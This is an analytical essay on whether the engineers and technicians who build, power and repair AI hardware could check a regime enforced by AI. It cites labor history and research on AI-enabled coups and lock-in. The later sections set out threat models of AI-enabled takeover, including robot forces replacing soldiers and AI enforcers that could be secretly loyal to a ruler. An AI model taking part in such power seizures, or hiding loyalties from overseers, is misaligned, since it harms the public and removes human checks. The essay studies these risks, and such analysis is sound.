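# Whether the workers who run chip factories and data centers would keep leverage over a regime enforced by AI

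## The people AI hardware depends on, and what gives them leverage

An AI-enforced regime is a government that relies mainly on AI systems, instead of human officials, police and soldiers, to uphold its founding rules and aims. No government works this way today. People who study the long-term future care about such regimes because they could lead to lock-in, where some feature of society becomes very likely to last for a very long time. Earlier rulers needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could change their minds or refuse. A ruler who used software for surveillance, judgment and punishment would need far fewer of them.

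A regime enforced by AI would still need people for physical upkeep. AI programs run on chips in data centers, which need electricity and cooling day and night. When a cooling pump fails, someone has to replace it. The engineers, technicians and power workers who make, power, cool and repair AI hardware are its maintainers. On one view, they could strike, work slowly or withhold what they know, and so check a regime that no longer needs loyal police or clerks. On the opposing view, robots and automated factories would end the regime's dependence on maintainers before they could make much use of it. Both arguments start from who the maintainers are, how many there are and how long it would take to train others.

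### From the fab to the power station

An AI chip begins in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. At the end of 2025 it had 90,557 employees, among them 24,917 technicians and 44,690 "professionals", a group that includes its engineers. Automated systems already carry the wafers between machines in a modern fab, so workers spend much of their time maintaining equipment and finding out why a batch went wrong.

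The average TSMC employee had 8.9 years of service and received about 90 hours of training in 2025. Those hours understate how much there is to learn, because under TSMC's training model, 70% of learning comes from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and only 10% from courses. TSMC also hired more than 9,200 people that year, about a tenth of its workforce, so it can absorb newcomers, but they learn alongside experienced colleagues who would be absent in a strike. However, TSMC has spent years recording what its employees know, and it registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025.

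Fabs rely on another company for their most demanding machines, the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes the Dutch firm as the only manufacturer of these machines in the world. ASML has more than 44,000 full-time-equivalent staff and 5,100 suppliers. Its field service engineers install and repair the machines inside customers' fabs, and ASML counts around 10,000 people in customer support, including these engineers and other specialists. A stopped machine can cost the customer thousands of euros a minute. In Arizona, where TSMC and Intel are both expanding, the Arizona Commerce Authority (2025) put ASML's workforce at about 700, including hundreds of engineers who work inside the region's fabs.

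ASML's *Our business strategy* describes the working day of one of them, a second-line EUV support engineer in Chandler. The day starts at seven with the night team's report on the past 12 hours' problems and what it did about each. The engineer then ranks the most urgent faults and divides the tasks with first-line colleagues. In early 2026, ASML announced a net cut of around 1,700 positions but expected customer support work like this to keep growing, according to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026).

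When it opened a training center in Taiwan, ASML (2020) said a novice needs 18 months to become an EUV engineer who can work independently. Cherney, reporting for Reuters in November 2025 on the company's new academy in Phoenix, gives three to six months for simple maintenance and longer for complex repairs. A regime in a hurry might therefore get by for a while with people who can do only simple maintenance. The Taiwanese center planned to train 360 engineers a year with 14 trainers. ASML designed the Phoenix academy to train more than 1,000 a year and expects to reach 2,000.

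Two details in Cherney's report weaken the engineers' position somewhat. Chipmakers can pay ASML to train their own staff, so the skill is not confined to ASML. The company's favorite recruits are veterans who serviced fighter jets in the US Navy or Air Force, so a government with an air force already has promising candidates, though it would still need trainers willing to teach them.

In the next step, packaging, machines cut the wafer into chips and mount each processor beside stacks of memory on a shared base. TSMC does much of this itself, so its headcount includes many of the people involved. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply most of the memory. Electronics manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the packaged chips into servers. Server assembly is more like other electronics work than like chipmaking, so its workers would probably be the easiest in the supply chain for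 a regime to replace.

The servers go to a data center. Microsoft (2026) announced in June that its first facility in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, was fully operational, with nearly 550 full-time employees on site. The company calls it the world's most powerful supercomputer. A fact sheet from Microsoft (2025) lists jobs in IT operations, mechanical and electrical engineering, building maintenance, security and "critical environments", the industry's term for the power and cooling systems that must not fail.

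Some of these jobs take little time to learn. In 2027, the cloud company Oracle will start a paid 12-week course for data center technicians that requires no degree or experience (Pitcock 2026, *Project Jupiter*). Other skills are scarcer. In a 2024 survey by the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, 51% of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates (Quartz 2026). A third reported significant skills gaps in electrical roles, and 30% reported them in mechanical roles.

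Estimates of permanent staff vary widely, and those for the site in Abilene, Texas, conflict. The site's principal developer is contractually required to maintain just 57 jobs, while Quartz expects the actual number to be in the low hundreds. Pitcock (2026) writes in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that Oracle's sites typically employ more than a thousand people once they are running and growing. The estimates may differ partly because a developer's payroll leaves out the tenant's technicians. Oracle also has an interest in reporting large numbers, because it is making the case for its campuses to the towns around them. Microsoft's count is the firmest because it covers people already at work. *Made in Wisconsin*, also from Microsoft, is the source for the size of the construction crew at Microsoft's site on the busiest days.

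| Site | Construction workers | Permanent staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Nearly 10,000 over two years; more than 3,000 on peak days | Nearly 550 in June 2026 | Microsoft; Microsoft |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle and others) | More than 8,000 by March 2026 | Low hundreds, or more than 1,000 if typical of Oracle's sites | Quartz; Pitcock |
| Southern New Mexico (Oracle) | More than 2,700 in July 2026 | About 1,500 expected | Pitcock |
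| Louisiana (Meta) | Roughly 5,000 | About 500 expected | Quartz |
| La Porte, Indiana (Microsoft) | 2,000 | Up to 600 planned | Quartz |

The chain ends at the power station, where staffing depends heavily on the type of plant. A large gas-fired station typically runs with a few dozen people, and a nuclear one with several hundred. Some data centers now generate their own power. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe plans to hire turbine plant operators alongside its data center technicians, in a team of somewhat more than 100. The operators rely on tradespeople to maintain boilers, pipes and wiring. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts an apprenticeship in the skilled trades at four to five years. That is far longer than the basic course for a data center technician, and longer than ASML's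 estimate for training an EUV engineer, though the engineer may well start with years of technical education.

### Building, running and repairing

Most of the people in this chain build new capacity. CSIS estimates that each megawatt of data center takes about 5 person-years of skilled labor, each megawatt of power generation about 6, and each megawatt of transmission 0.05. A one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) campus with matching new power stations would therefore take roughly 11,000 person-years. Microsoft estimates 12.1 million hours of construction work for its Wisconsin data centers, or about 6,000 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. If the builders stopped work, a regime could not add capacity, but it would keep the computing power it already had, so the stoppage might matter little to a regime that wanted only to stay in power.

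Running existing AI hardware takes fewer people than building it, but they are needed all the time. Operators monitor the temperature, power supply and alarms, and respond when something drifts out of range. A walkout by the staff of a data center or power station would therefore threaten computing that the regime is using that day. Chips already in service don't depend on the factory that made them, so a walkout there would hurt the regime only as old chips failed or as it fell behind a rival that was still buying new ones.

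If repairs stopped, a backlog would build up, and how quickly it hurt a regime would depend on how often machines failed and how many spare parts the regime had stockpiled. Repair is also the work that depends most on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down. For about ten years, ASML has run a program to keep the PAS 5500, a lithography machine from the early 1990s, in service until at least 2035. Nearly all of these machines still run. One obstacle the company lists is the loss of knowledge as experienced engineers retire, and its remedies have included recovering documentation and reverse engineering. Even the firm that designed a machine can lose part of its understanding of it, though it can recover that understanding if it has time and engineers who are willing to help.

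### Four conditions of leverage

Leverage is the ability to win a concession by stopping or degrading work that the other side needs. A worker can do a vital job and still have no leverage. Four conditions determine whether a vital job gives a worker leverage.

**Dependence** means that the regime needs the work. A restaurant depends on its only cook to serve dinner, but not on its window cleaner. Among maintainers, the regime depends most on those who keep present systems running and least on those who would build the next ones.

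**Irreplaceability** means that the regime cannot quickly replace workers with other people or machines. Training time is a rough measure of this. An entry-level data center technician needs 12 weeks of training, and an EUV engineer needs 18 months to work independently. Replacement could be faster if the regime lures back retired staff or brings in foreigners. It could also be slower, because the people best able to teach replacements are often the ones on strike.

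**Endurance** means that the regime cannot outlast the stoppage. Tenants who withhold rent can put pressure on a landlord with a mortgage payment due soon, but a landlord with ample savings can wait until they give in. Workers have bills too, and a regime that controls wages, housing or food can shorten the time they can hold out.

**Coordination** means that the workers can act together. If one supermarket cashier walks out, the queue gets longer, but if all of them walk out on a Saturday morning, the shop shuts. The 550 people at Mount Pleasant share a workplace, which makes coordination easier, but the maintainers as a whole work for dozens of companies in many countries, under different laws, and most of them will never meet.

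All four conditions must hold at once, and American construction unions show that a strong position on one is not enough. For *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, Levy (2026) interviewed Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union. An internal survey had found the union's members on more than 90% of data center projects in the United States. Yet McManus thought that if they refused to work, "the data centers would still be getting built." The union is organized and its work is necessary, but contractors can hire other workers. A survey by the contractors' association suggested that only about a third of the labor on such projects is unionized. McManus has a reason to play down the union's power, because the boom has brought it record membership and it doesn't want to stop the work. An EUV engineer would also be much harder to replace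 than a construction worker.

Scarce skills alone would not be enough to give an engineer leverage, because the regime has to hold out only until replacements are ready. If it takes 18 months to train a new EUV engineer and the regime has enough working chips to last two years, it can refuse every demand and wait.

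## The case that these workers remain a check on a regime

No single author has made the full case that maintainers could check an AI-enforced regime. Its parts come from a theorist of nonviolent resistance, several sociologists, a scholar of energy politics and a labor organizer, and some of them wrote long before data centers mattered to politics. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

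1. Rulers have no power of their own. They draw it from the cooperation of the people they rule, including people whose skills they need.
2. AI does not free a ruler from this need, because it is "still wholly dependent on human labor to function", in the words of Jacobin's *The Sorcerer’s Apprentice Problem in the Age of AI* (2026).
3. Some of the people who supply that labor work at points where a small stoppage does damage far beyond the workplace.
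4. The regime cannot replace these people, or manage without their work, for as long as they can hold out.
5. They can organize, and they can keep going when the regime punishes them.
6. Workers who can stop production can use that power to win political concessions as well as pay.
7. Therefore, maintainers can check an AI-enforced regime until machines can do their work.

### Why rulers need the people they rule

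The best-known account of how rulers depend on other people is *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, by the American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990). He lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who help, their skills and knowledge, the habits and beliefs that lead people to obey, material resources, and sanctions (punishments). Each depends to some degree on cooperation. If workers stop work, officials ignore instructions and soldiers stop enforcing orders, in large enough numbers and for long enough, the ruler has no more power than anyone else.

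AI would replace many of these helpers. Sharp also held that rulers need more assistance as their control becomes more extensive and detailed. But with AI surveillance, a government could watch far more people without hiring many more staff. The ruler would still need the maintainers for their skills and knowledge.

Sharp thought that disobedience thwarts a ruler in proportion to how many people and institutions refuse and how much the ruler depends on them. Even a group as small as these workers could therefore matter a lot if the regime depended on it heavily. But he expected a serious threat only when large numbers refused at once, usually through their own organizations. A united ruling group can deal with unorganized subjects one at a time.

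In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, the social scientist Brian Martin (1989) objects that simply dividing people into rulers and subjects hides the divisions among the subjects. Workers differ in status, skill and pay, and a ruler may have secured the loyalty of some with special favors. Maintainers would be obvious candidates for such favors. Martin adds that technology affects how easily people can withdraw support, because a community that can feed and shelter itself is better able to resist. Even so, he considers Sharp's theory far more useful to activists than theories that start from capitalism or bureaucracy.

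### Two sources of workers' power

In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000) distinguishes the structural power workers have because of their place in the economy from the associational power they gain by forming organizations such as unions, political parties and works councils.

Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) divides structural power further into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they can live without a wage. They have workplace bargaining power when they work in a tightly integrated process, where a stoppage at one point halts work at many others, as when a rail strike leaves factories without parts.

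In Silver's terms, EUV engineers have mainly marketplace bargaining power, data center technicians have mainly workplace bargaining power, and power station operators may have both. Electricians have marketplace power now, since CSIS reports that industry leaders increasingly see labor as a limit on AI, alongside chips and electricity. Google has responded with a $10 million grant to train more electricians, which would weaken that power over time.

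Arrighi and Silver, in *Labor Movements and Capital Migration*, argue that the assembly line made car workers easier to replace but allowed a small group to halt a whole plant. In the winter of 1936–37, strikers occupied key General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan. The company was making 50,000 cars a month in December but made only 125 in the first week of February. In 1949, the labor economist John Dunlop similarly distinguished a strategic position in production from skill, according to New Politics' *In search of worker strategy*. If AI made maintenance easier to learn, the few people left on site might keep some of their power. But Arrighi and Silver also note that the federal and state governments were unwilling to break the Flint strike by force, and an AI-enforced regime might be willing to do so.

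The historian John Womack thinks workers' strategic position matters more than their organization, and he treats the power they gain by organizing (associational power) as largely a product of that position. In *No Magic Bullet*, Katy Fox-Hodess (2023) began her research on dockworkers with a similar view and came to the opposite one. Ports are central to trade everywhere, yet dockworkers' unions are weak where unions in general are weak. Colombia's dockworkers had a powerful national union until the government privatized the ports in the early 1990s. The union collapsed overnight, and three decades later dockworkers were still struggling for basic recognition.

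Fox-Hodess also found that workers with the most power to disrupt can be the most politically vulnerable. Their strikes hurt other workers and the public, and a government can use force more easily once public opinion turns against them. In Portugal and Chile, dockworkers reduced this risk by building alliances with unemployed people and students. Maintainers would need similar allies, especially if hospitals and banks relied on the same data centers as the police.

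Chip workers have already found it hard to organize. A former Silicon Valley chip worker who reviewed Womack's book for The Nation recalls being blacklisted and seeing most of the people in one union drive lose their jobs. Mass production of chips then left the area in the 1980s. Silver points out that unions have historically relied on laws guaranteeing the right to organize, and an AI-enforced regime could repeal those laws.

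### Coal, oil and choke points

Timothy Mitchell uses the history of coal in *Carbon democracy* (2009) to argue that workers who control a vital supply can gain political power. In the late nineteenth century, industrial countries drew their energy from a few large coalfields. The coal travelled along a few railways and canals, so workers at the main junctions could cut off supplies to factories and cities. Miners also worked underground with little supervision and fought to keep that freedom. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries. Some strikes failed, but Mitchell argues that the threat of losing coal supplies helped push industrialists and their political allies into accepting universal suffrage and welfare programs.

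The shift from coal to oil weakened the workers' position. Oil rises under natural pressure, so it takes fewer people to extract, and they stay above ground where managers can watch them. Pipelines and pumps replaced much of the railway labor. If a strike stopped production in one place, tankers could bring oil from another. Mitchell compares coal's routes to a tree with a single trunk and oil's to an electrical grid, where the flow can switch around a blockage. He also reports that American planners after the Second World War supported Europe's shift to oil partly to undermine its coal miners. Oil workers could still sometimes stop the flow. In 1948 they did so for two weeks at an Iraqi pumping station, until the company surrounded them and cut off their food.

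Critics think Mitchell gives too much weight to the fuel itself. Smith-Nonini and Nonini (2014), in *Fueling the neoliberal turn*, say he neglects many other ways labor shaped democracy. A reviewer for Humanities Underground complains that relations between physical objects end up deciding everything in his account. Even the sympathetic *Why I Love Teaching Carbon Democracy*, published by Energy Humanities, warns that the contrast between coal and oil risks oversimplifying. Mitchell does say that he is not deriving politics from forms of energy, and that people had to build alliances to turn coal into political power. The argument about maintainers needs only his more modest claim that a position on a narrow supply route gave organized workers a threat they would otherwise have lacked.

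The supply of advanced chips resembles that of coal because it passes through a bottleneck at ASML and TSMC. A working data center is more like an oil terminal. Its staff is small and easy for managers to watch, and its operator can often shift computing to another site. A regime would notice the absence of data center workers first, but on Mitchell's account they have the least power of any workers in the chain, unless they can stop many sites at once.

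### The turbine and transformer plants

Ben Carroll, who organizes workers in the American South, believes that the AI build-out has created a new choke point. His article *Workers Have a Secret Weapon Against the AI Build-Out* (Jacobin, May 2026) starts with the shortage of electricity. New data centers need gas turbines to generate power and large transformers to help deliver it. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries supply more than 75% of the world's gas turbines, and customers have booked orders into 2030. Customers usually wait more than a year for large turbines and transformers.

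The three companies' main American turbine plants employ roughly 4,500 people: more than 2,500 in South Carolina, around 1,500 in North Carolina and more than 500 in Georgia. Several important transformer plants are in the same region. Carroll infers that a stoppage at these plants would affect the whole build-out, which gives their workers "powerful leverage" over it. His organization, the Southern Workers Assembly, already recruits people to take jobs in electric vehicle and battery plants and organize from within. It is starting to do the same in power equipment. Carroll hopes these workers will join a general strike on May Day 2028, with demands on automation, the climate and the distribution of AI companies' profits.

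The long order books support Carroll's claim of a bottleneck, because a plant already working through years of orders can't easily make up lost production. But the 75% figure covers the companies' output worldwide, so a strike at the American plants would leave part of the supply untouched. Carroll also mentions that buyers are turning to batteries and to smaller turbines adapted from jet engines. The workers are at an early stage of organizing, in a region where the Economic Policy Institute describes a long history of suppressing worker organizing. In Wright's terms, they have considerable structural power but little associational power so far.

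### From economic to political leverage

Like a strike by construction workers, a shutdown of the turbine plants would still leave the regime with the computing it already had.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the build-out of chip factories and data centers comes before the regime. Carroll wants workers to bargain now, while AI companies still need more capacity and governments still tolerate strikes. Concessions won in this period might prevent an AI-enforced regime from forming, though they would not give anyone leverage over an existing one. Defenders can also reply that a regime with powerful rivals has to keep advancing. Silver found that workers' bargaining power grew with the rivalries and wars of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when states needed them in factories and at the front. Governments extended workers' rights to secure their loyalty. This reply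 is weak if the regime has no serious rival.

Many of the workers involved may also have no wish to resist. A representative of union electricians in Virginia spends long hours at council meetings defending new data centers, and told KTTZ (2026) that "we build 97% of them." Brown Political Review's *Bargaining Chips* points out that the people who build AI infrastructure may not be the ones whose jobs it threatens. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues more hopefully that public opposition to AI puts construction unions in a good position to make demands, but the demands it describes concern safety, job protection and a share of profits.

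A regime could meet demands like these without giving up any control. Wright describes a type of compromise in which workers refrain from disruption in return for material concessions from employers. Some employers also pay above the market rate because it costs less than watching their staff closely. Buying the loyalty of so few maintainers would be cheap. An extra $200,000 a year for each of the 550 employees at Microsoft's Mount Pleasant site would come to $110 million, a small sum for a government.

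However, workers who first demand better pay sometimes go on to demand political change. Silver notes that the new industrial workforces of Spain, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea won better wages and also helped bring democracy in the 1970s and 1980s. She cites the political scientist Ruth Collier, who found that unions and labor parties played an important part in the great majority of transitions in that period. According to Mitchell, Saudi oil workers initially protested against poor treatment and racial discrimination, but by 1956 they were demanding a constitution and the right to form political parties. The authorities imprisoned or deported their leaders. A ban on unions can also turn a pay dispute into a political one, because workers need the right to organize to keep what they win.

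Some technology workers already make political demands. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026) declares that its signatories "will not stand for" the use of their labor for mass surveillance or war. Signing a statement is much less risky than striking under a dictatorship, so this is only weak evidence of what maintainers would do.

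Earlier socialists disagreed about whether strikes could bring down a government. Mitchell recounts that Friedrich Engels dismissed the general strike in 1873, arguing that workers organized enough to carry one out could already overthrow the state. After the Russian strikes of 1905, Rosa Luxemburg replied that separate economic struggles could join into a revolution without a unified movement to lead them. Maintainers would be too few to overthrow a state by force of numbers, so they would need either a stoppage the regime could not survive or one that spread to other people.

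Maintainers could check a regime without overthrowing it by winning limits on what it does. In *The AI curse* (2026), the legal scholar Stephen Holmes argues that powerful people accepted democratic limits because they needed the people they governed. Most workers might lose that protection in a highly automated economy. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti imagines every podcaster in the world going on strike and concludes that nothing would happen. Maintainers would be among the last workers rulers still needed, and they could use that position to bargain for everyone or only for themselves. Fox-Hodess's research gives them a selfish reason to include others, because a government can crush a strike more easily when nobody outside the workplace has a stake in it.

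## The case that automation removes the check

The opposing view is that although rulers have always needed other people's help, AI will end that need. Its most detailed version is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI) probably could keep an institution and its aims in place for millions of years, but say little about how likely anyone is to try this.

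### Supporters who cannot turn on the ruler

The case begins with the reasons past governments fell. Foreign armies invaded, leaders grew old and died, new technologies changed people's values, and people inside the country rebelled. Some rebellions succeeded because essential supporters, such as the army, launched a coup or chose not to stop one. If AI systems that shared the regime's goals did those supporters' work, nobody could betray it in this way. Other rebels might still try to win by force, but a regime with a large enough military advantage would defeat them.

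The same argument applies to maintainers. The regime's AI systems could produce its energy and materials as well as command its army, so opponents could not seriously harm it "by inaction", which includes going on strike. They would have to attack the regime, and it could watch for attacks.

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes from the start that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, including changing a cooling pump and working out why an EUV machine has stopped. Its argument therefore applies only once AI can do the maintenance, and it cannot show that maintainers would lack leverage before then. People who think maintainers would have leverage also expect them to lose it at that point, so the two sides disagree only about the years before.

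The authors add that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough for a stable regime, but they do not say which areas. If AI were well below human level at maintenance, the regime would still have to manage the people who did that work.

They also assume that, with enough time and effort, developers will learn to make AI reliably loyal. If this effort fails, they expect disloyal AI systems to end up in charge, which would not restore the workers' influence.

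Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts earlier, with how a small group could seize power. The paper grants, as Sharp did, that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce. It argues that AI workers loyal to one person could remove this need and make strikes against a new ruler ineffective. This assumes AI that can control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual laborers. The paper cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it accepts that robots need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks, and low running costs don't help a regime if its robots can't do the repair.

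In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where soldiers took power but discontent was so widespread that they eventually handed it back to a more democratic government. They needed the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace people who refuse to cooperate.

### How people lose leverage when their work loses value

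A regime might stop needing people without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human work. It predicts that companies and governments will adopt AI to keep up with their competitors, and that each step will weaken their tie to human interests. It expects unions to lose leverage once employers can use AI instead of workers. The paper also points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or let the government fall. Automated forces would do neither, and they might predict protests and shut them down before they put any pressure on the state.

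Much of the economic argument concerns cognitive work, such as analysis and decision-making. An AI that can design a cooling system may not be able to replace a leaking valve in one. So the argument gives more reason to expect programmers and clerks to lose their leverage than to expect maintenance workers to lose theirs at the same time.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument by comparing AI with oil. Most people's power comes from being able to do useful work. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Drago and Laine say such states invest only what it takes to get the oil out of the ground and to the ports. They expect governments that live on AI revenue to treat their citizens the same way.

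But an oil state still needs its oil workers, and in this comparison the maintainers are the oil workers. The comparison therefore suggests a regime that neglects most of the population but still needs a few people and takes care to keep them at work.

Maintainers might not have much power even if they are among the last people with useful work. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. One possible cause is competition from people who have lost other jobs. Drago and Laine expect some displaced office workers to move into manual trades. A regime might therefore find thousands of applicants to replace striking data center technicians, though few of them could do an EUV engineer's work.

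Kulveit and colleagues also predict that when people expect machines to take over a job, they will stop training for it, and companies will stop paying for the training. If this happened before the machines were ready, experienced maintainers would become scarcer and their bargaining power would rise for a while.

### Replacing the maintainers or reducing their number

Automation could end the workers' leverage in two ways, which writers who make this case do not clearly separate. Machines could do all the work that keeps AI hardware running, or they could do so much of it that the regime could pay, watch or coerce the few people still needed.

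The regime would no longer depend on human maintainers if machines replaced all of them. This would be very hard to achieve, because machines would have to make and repair the robots as well as the chips and power stations. Ajeya Cotra calls systems that could do all this "self-sufficient AI". If even one essential job still required people, the regime would depend on the people who did it.

If automation only reduces the number of workers, the regime still depends on those who remain, but it can weaken the other conditions for their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues note that oil-rich states already use their wealth to keep the loyalty of important groups such as the military. A regime could do the same with its few remaining maintainers.

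The regime could also arrange the work so that no single group of workers was essential. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a regime does not need perfectly loyal AI for every essential task if it has several services that are unlikely to fail together. The same approach would work with human crews. A regime that needed two data centers could run three, each with its own staff, and survive a walkout at any one of them.

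But a smaller workforce also has some advantages for the workers. Fifty technicians can reach an agreement more easily than 5,000, and if the regime jails ten of them, it loses a fifth of its experts. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described labor as something valuable that nobody can seize, even though a government can lock up the worker. Guards can make an engineer come to work, but they may not be able to tell how hard she is trying to find a fault.

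Borders also limit this route. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution that dominates the world. A regime in one country could not threaten ASML's engineers in the Netherlands as it could threaten its own technicians. Nor could it arrange a backup supplier of EUV machines.

Even so, having fewer maintainers is a more serious objection to the maintainers' case than replacing them all. Reducing their number needs far less capable robots, so it could begin years earlier, in the period when maintainers are supposed to have leverage.

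### If the enforcers arrive before the repair robots

AI systems that can enforce a ruler's orders may well arrive before robots that can maintain the hardware. A drone can find and threaten a person even if it can't undo a bolt. Drago and Laine think robotics is further away than AGI, and suggest that people may keep earning money from manual work for a while after AI takes over computer work.

Taking power may also require less automation than keeping the machines running. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. A ruler might therefore need to automate only part of the army, whereas a regime that automated a tenth of its maintenance would still need people for the rest.

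This gap may be short. The same authors think AI could speed up research so much that many powerful capabilities appear at around the same time. In one of their scenarios, a company first builds factories and general-purpose robots, and its chief executive then orders the robots to make the drones used to seize power. Maintainers would have no leverage left by the time that regime began.

If there is a gap, it might protect the public. The regime would have lost its human police and soldiers but would still need its technicians, and its means of punishing them would run on the hardware they maintain. If that hardware failed, the regime would have no human forces to go on making arrests for a time. A would-be ruler who understood this might wait for better robots before seizing power, giving everyone else more time to prevent it. One who did not wait might face the same problem as Ghana's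 soldiers did, but a far smaller group of people could cause it.

A regime might instead use the gap to suppress the maintainers while it built their replacements. Davidson describes a president who first uses loyal military robots to send protesters home. The president then replaces disobedient officials with AI and jails anyone who openly refuses to go along. The regime would have to be more patient with maintainers, because it could not yet replace them. It could raise their pay, arrest the organizers and put the rest to work installing and training the robots that would take their jobs. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a ruling group could begin by making itself safe for only a few decades and add to its stability later.

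In that case, maintainers would struggle to keep anything they won. Drago and Laine discuss research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on why some oil-rich autocracies look after their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in states like Oman to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine accept that such threats have worked, but reply that a regime can return to repression once the danger has passed. They also expect AI to help the regime spot nearly every threat in advance.

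A promise to maintainers would be especially weak, because both sides would know that the workers were losing the power to enforce it. They would do better to demand changes that could outlast their leverage, such as the return of human police and soldiers who could refuse orders. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups with different aims could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them, so maintainers could also demand that the regime's AI enforcers uphold the agreement. They would then have to check that the new systems were not secretly loyal to the ruler, which *AI-Enabled Coups* warns could be very difficult.

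Maintainers would also have to act early, perhaps before most people saw any need. Hadshar expects that many people may not notice power becoming concentrated, and that some of those who could resist will be benefiting too much from AI to try. A strike over a danger that few people recognize would have little public support, but by the time the danger was obvious, robots might be ready to do the maintainers' work.

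Which of these outcomes is more likely depends largely on three lengths of time, all counted from the day the maintainers stop work:

- *H* is how long the hardware can meet the regime's needs without them.
- *R* is how long the regime needs to replace them with other people or robots.
- *W* is how long the workers can hold out.

The workers can force a concession only if *H* is shorter than both *R* and *W*. Suppose the hardware would last 6 months (*H*), replacements would take 24 (*R*), and the workers could hold out for 9 (*W*). The regime would have to settle or lose its computing. Three years later, it might have stored enough spare parts to last 18 months, and better robots might have cut the replacement time to 12. The workers would then lose if their savings hadn't grown.

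## How long AI hardware keeps running when its maintainers stop

Comparing *H*, *R* and *W* means assuming that the hardware works perfectly until it fails. A regime would more likely lose computing capacity gradually, and it might tolerate substantial losses rather than give in to the workers. Its choice would depend on how fast the losses grew and how much the workers demanded.

### When conceding costs less than waiting

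A regime that weighs only costs will yield if the losses it expects before the workers give up, or before it replaces them, exceed the cost of conceding. Counting in months from the start of the stoppage, it yields if:

*s*(1) × *L*(1) + *s*(2) × *L*(2) + *s*(3) × *L*(3) + … > *C*

- *L*(*t*) is what the regime would lose in month *t* if the stoppage were still going on, such as arrests it could not make or ground it lost to a rival. It stays near zero while spare capacity covers the failures.
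- *s*(*t*) is the probability that the stoppage is still going on in month *t*. It falls as the workers run short of money and as the regime trains replacements.
- *C* is the cost of conceding. It includes both the demand itself and the risk that other groups will copy a successful strike.

Suppose the regime would lose 20 units by conceding. The stoppage would do no harm for three months, then the regime would lose 10 units a month until replacements arrived at the end of the sixth. If the regime were sure the workers would hold out, it would expect to lose 30 units by refusing, so it would concede. If it saw only a 50% chance of the stoppage lasting into those last three months, it would expect to lose 15 and would refuse. The workers could then get it to concede with a strike fund, which raises *s*, or a smaller demand, which lowers *C*.

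The regime can also put off the decision. It loses almost nothing by waiting while the hardware runs normally, so it has good reason to see whether the workers give up first and to settle only when losses are about to begin. How soon losses begin depends on which maintainers have stopped.

### From days to years

Power station workers could have the quickest effect. Grids store little electricity, so power stations must generate it as people use it. A data center's batteries usually last minutes, long enough for backup generators to start, and the generators commonly have fuel for a day or two. If the power station workers left and nobody replaced them, data centers could shut down within days.

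A cooling failure can shut down a rack of servers within moments, though it usually affects only part of a site. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*, by Bode, King and colleagues, describes more than eight years of faults at Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. One large fan cooled each of its 288 racks, and a rack turned itself off almost at once if its fan failed, which happened only ten times. The refrigerant units, each serving four racks, needed more attention because their valve controls wore out and their pump gaskets leaked. They also caused only ten interruptions, partly because staff caught many other faults early and eventually replaced every gasket.

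Without technicians, broken servers would pile up over months. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that diagnoses faults in Google's data centers. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts, and a fault in one stops the whole machine. The AI identifies the faulty part, but a technician does the repair, often by unplugging the part and plugging it back in. A novice could do that, so a regime might replace some of these technicians quickly.

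Other repairs depend on the manufacturer. *SIGMA* (2025) found that repair times on a cluster of roughly 2,000 AI chips depended mainly on when outside companies could service them. A stock of spare parts can make up for an absent supplier. Blue Waters was still running more than five years after its maker stopped producing that type of system, because the maker had delivered whole racks retired by other customers for use as spares. Bode and colleagues expected the spares to last several more years.

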